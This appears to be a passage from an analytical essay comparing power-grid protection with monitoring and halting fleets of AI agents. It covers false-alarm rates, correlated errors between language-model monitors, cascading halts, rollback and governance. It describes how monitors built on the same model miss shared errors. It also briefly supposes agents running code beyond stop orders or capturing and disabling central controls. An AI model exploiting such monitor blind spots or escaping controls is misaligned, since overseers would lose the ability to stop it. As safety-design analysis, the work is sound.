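Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 groups of agents once a minute, and each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm that halts the group. That is 14.4 million checks a day and, on average, 144 false halts. If one real cascade occurs a month and the monitor catches 99% of them, the share of halts that are justified is

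0.99 / (0.99 + 144 × 30) ≈ 0.02%

Staff would see more than 4,000 false halts for each justified one. A better detection rate would barely help, since even perfect detection would add only 0.01 justified halts a month.

Requiring agreement between independent signals would help enormously. If two signals each have the same 1 in 100,000 false-alarm rate, both give a false alarm on the same check once in 10 billion checks, or about once in 23 months. The catch is the word "independent". If p is the false-alarm rate of each signal and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

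p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

When p is tiny, the second term dominates unless ρ is tiny too:

| Arrangement | False halts | Real cascades caught | Share of halts justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 144 a day | 99% | 0.02% |
| Both of two independent signals | One in about 23 months | 98% | 96% |
| At least two of three independent signals | One in about 8 months | 99.97% | 89% |
| Both of two signals, ρ = 0.4 | 58 a day | 98% | 0.06% |
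| Both of two signals, ρ = 0.7 | 101 a day | 99% | 0.03% |

To bring false halts below one a day, two signals would need a correlation under 0.007.

The correlations of 0.4 and 0.7 come from an experiment in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), in which language-model agents bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Errors by agents using the same model had a correlation of 0.70. By the formula used above for data centres that disconnect together, ten such agents are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and raising the number to 40 made almost no difference. Using different families of model lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. Part of the correlation came from a common training step that teaches models to prefer the answers people like. In one comparison on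 a small model, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

These were fairly small models answering questions they often got wrong, so the correlation between rare false alarms could be quite different. But other studies also found that models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

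Jo (2026) objects in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such figures depend on the baseline. Two models may agree more than chance predicts because some questions are hard for everyone. This is a fair criticism of the claim that AI companies have made their models too alike. The designer of a voting scheme still has a problem, because a case that fools both monitors causes a false halt whatever the reason. But the reason affects the remedy, since buying a second model from another company will not help much if the case itself is hard.

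By inference, the second signal should be of a different kind. One monitor could be a language model that reads the agents' messages, and the other could be ordinary software that counts connections to unfamiliar addresses. Another reason to use different kinds is that a monitor built on the same model as the agents could overlook mistakes it would make itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it tended to accept wrong answers that matched its own.

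Grid relays do far better than the single monitor in the example. WECC counted 1,223 protection system operations in the last quarter of 2025, so the 53 misoperations amount to 4.3%. Six of the 53 were failures to trip or slow trips, which leaves at most 47 needless operations, about one every two days across the western grid. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a rate of nearly 6% for 2024 in the region MRO oversees, the region's lowest in six years.

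Relays have this record partly because real faults are common. If the agents in the example had 144 real cascades a day instead of one a month, about half the halts would be justified with the same monitor. Most of WECC's operations also involve relays that protect single pieces of equipment. For a scheme that responds to rare, grid-wide emergencies, the odds that an operation is justified are closer to those for the agent monitor.

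Even when few halts are justified, the tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what a halt does. With 144 false halts a day among 10,000 groups, each group stops needlessly about once in 69 days. If it can resume after ten minutes, it loses 0.01% of its working time, which many companies would accept. But the same rate would be far too high if stopping the group corrupted a payment system.

### What a safe halt means

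Load shedding harms the customers who lose power, but it relieves everyone else. A disconnected district draws nothing from the grid and usually supplies nothing that other districts need. Halting an agent that runs a service for others is more like tripping a generator. Suppose each agent in a large system relies on five others, and a monitor halts 1% of all agents at random. About 5% of the remaining agents lose at least one agent they rely on. If those stop too, each halted agent stops five more on average, and the halt becomes a cascade with r = 5.

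Self-driving taxis provide a physical example. On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo ran about 1,000 vehicles, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests caused a backlog and the delays added to congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars that stopped in the road and blocked intersections.

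Stopping to ask is safe when one car does it at one junction, but it fails when hundreds do it at once. Suppose 100 staff can each answer one request a minute, and an outage raises the number of requests from 20 to 150 a minute. The queue grows by 50 a minute, and after half an hour each new request waits 15 minutes. The same could happen to any group of agents that need human approval when they are unsure, because an unusual event makes them all unsure at the same time.

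Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first. That is hard to do if the company manages each car independently. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Unlike in the first stops, Waymo was managing the fleet as one system, with a place for each car and an order for the return.

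A software agent can stop halfway through a transaction. If it halts after sending a payment but before recording it, it may send the payment again when it restarts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, lists duplicated actions like this among the most serious failures of such agents. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back.

Many products also lack controls for stopping agents in stages. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they examined, but none for four that can run autonomously. Some business platforms only let a customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, much as if a grid operator could shed only all of the load or none of it.

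One inference from load shedding is that the first agents to stop should be those that nothing else relies on. The system could then refuse new tasks, let the remaining agents finish their current step, and keep essential services running at a reduced rate. As with Tomašev and colleagues' general pause, someone must decide in advance which agents are essential and update the list as agents take on new work. The right action also depends on the failure. Disconnecting customers made little sense when Spain's problem was high voltage, and a general pause could stop the agents that were repairing the damage.

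### What software can do that a grid cannot

An automatic stop order can reach a computer in well under a second, while a language model usually needs seconds to choose its next action. Protection can therefore act faster than the agents, probably by a wider margin than grid relays have. Agents meet this condition most clearly, but it covers only the last step in stopping them. During the Hugging Face incident, the slow steps were recognising the problem, deciding to act and reaching every running copy. A stop order also has no effect on a program that an agent has already published or started on someone else's computer.

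Software can also delay actions to allow more time for a response, which in Perrow's terms loosens the coupling. This is much harder to do with electricity, because a grid cannot hold power in a queue. Suppose one agent is misled and the number of misled agents doubles every three minutes. After half an hour, there would be 1,024. If the system held each message between agents for 15 minutes, each doubling would take 18 minutes, and only two agents would be misled after half an hour. However, a task with ten handovers would take two and a half hours longer. A designer could limit the delay to risky messages, such as those that carry new instructions or credentials.

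Another strength is that designers of an agent system can log every action from the start. Tomašev and colleagues propose a ledger in which each entry is cryptographically linked to the one before, so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. They argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single, very capable AI system, because the agents' interactions are visible from outside, while one model's reasoning is opaque. Their argument is strong when the agents operate in a market built for the purpose, but weaker when they meet on the open internet, where nobody keeps the ledger.

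Some actions can also be undone. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs an agent's actions and, if the task fails, reverses them starting with the latest. *POLAR* (2026) describes another system, STRATUS, which saves the state before each group of actions and has a separate "undo agent" restore it if necessary. But restoring an agent's memory is much easier than reversing its effects on the world, so *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the two separately. It also notes that some actions have no workable reversal.

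*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tries to measure how common such actions are by sorting 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. The safest class, which includes tools that only read data, has 333 tools. The least reversible class, which includes tools that send content to outsiders, has 115, or 57% of the tools outside the safest class. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance. One author reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and the review moved 67 tools to a less reversible class and six to a more reversible one.

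Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact reversal: a full record of the earlier state, the right to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. Even then, a reversal can do harm. In their tests on text files, restoring a saved copy also erased work someone else had added after the agent's edit. Merging the versions kept changes to separate paragraphs but could not resolve overlapping ones. The longer a problem goes unnoticed, the more later work depends on it, so the ability to undo actions makes early detection more valuable.

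### Authority over many owners

North American grid protection works across hundreds of companies because oversight bodies can compel them to take part. ReliabilityFirst's *Impact Report 2025* describes how this regional body monitors and enforces NERC's standards under authority from NERC and FERC. The arrangement developed over decades and through several blackouts, and it still struggles to keep up. Robb (2026), testifying for NERC in March, said that the balance between the pace of change and the grid's reliability needs was "out of calibration".

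No equivalent body oversees agents, and even a single agent may involve several companies. One develops the model, another builds the agent, a third uses it in its business, and others own the tools and websites it contacts. For customisable business agents, Staufer and colleagues found that neither the platform nor its customer fully controls or sees the other's part.

The best argument on the other side comes from the same study, in which nearly all of the 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Three companies could therefore stop most of them by refusing requests, without a new law. But doing so indiscriminately would halt hospitals' scheduling agents along with a runaway process, and it would not reach agents that run on openly available models. Relying on so few companies is also a danger in itself, because a fault in one model or an outage at one company could affect thousands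 of services at once.

Tomašev and colleagues would require each agent to have a registered identity, tied to a legal owner, before it enters their proposed market, much as a power plant must meet requirements before it connects to a grid. But an agent that never joins the market can still act on the internet, whereas an unconnected generator cannot disturb the grid. Companies may have a reason to stay out, since Tomašev and colleagues expect safety checks to make agents slower and more expensive to run. They also warn that anyone who captured the central controls, possibly including the agents themselves, could disable those controls or turn them into a weapon.

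The authority condition does not seem to hold today for AI agents in general, but governments and companies could probably create that authority, as they did for the grid. This too is an inference. Within one company that runs all its own agents, the authority already exists.

### What carries over without the physics

Several practices from the grid depend on organisation rather than electricity. The agent versions in this table are inferences from grid experience, not tested designs:

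| Grid practice | Possible form for agents |
|---|---|
| Alarms that check themselves | Insert a harmless imitation of a runaway process at random times, and page staff if the monitor misses it |
| Independent channels | Pair a language model that reads messages with ordinary software that counts spending, connections or new processes |
| Staged response | Slow new tasks, then stop optional agents, and stop essential ones last |
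| Review of interactions | Test each new automatic rule together with existing ones, including those of other companies |
| Investigation after every operation | Classify each halt as correct or mistaken, record the cause and share the results |

The review of interactions matters because two sensible rules can conflict, as they did near San Diego in 2011. If one company slows agents that send too many requests, and another restarts any agent that responds slowly, the restarted agents may resend their requests and add to the load.

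Investigating every operation becomes more useful as records accumulate. With 1,223 operations, WECC can measure its misoperation rate to within about one percentage point. If a company had halted agents ten times and been wrong once, its true error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. Companies would have to pool their records to learn much, as grid companies do because the rules require it.

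Other parts of grid protection rely on physics, and copying them for AI agents would be a mistake. Load-shedding relays can act separately because they all measure the same grid frequency and because disconnecting almost any customer reduces the same shortage. Agent monitors acting separately on local data would have no such shared signal, and no assurance that their actions would reduce the same problem. Arming tables would need a validated model of how failures spread, which does not yet exist for agents.

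The N-1 rule also needs a different form. Planners can list a grid's major elements and simulate the loss of each, but agents can create more agents, so a list of agents may change while someone is checking it. A system of agents would also usually survive the loss of any single agent easily. A more demanding rule, again by inference, would require essential services to keep running after the sudden loss of any one model and every agent that uses it.
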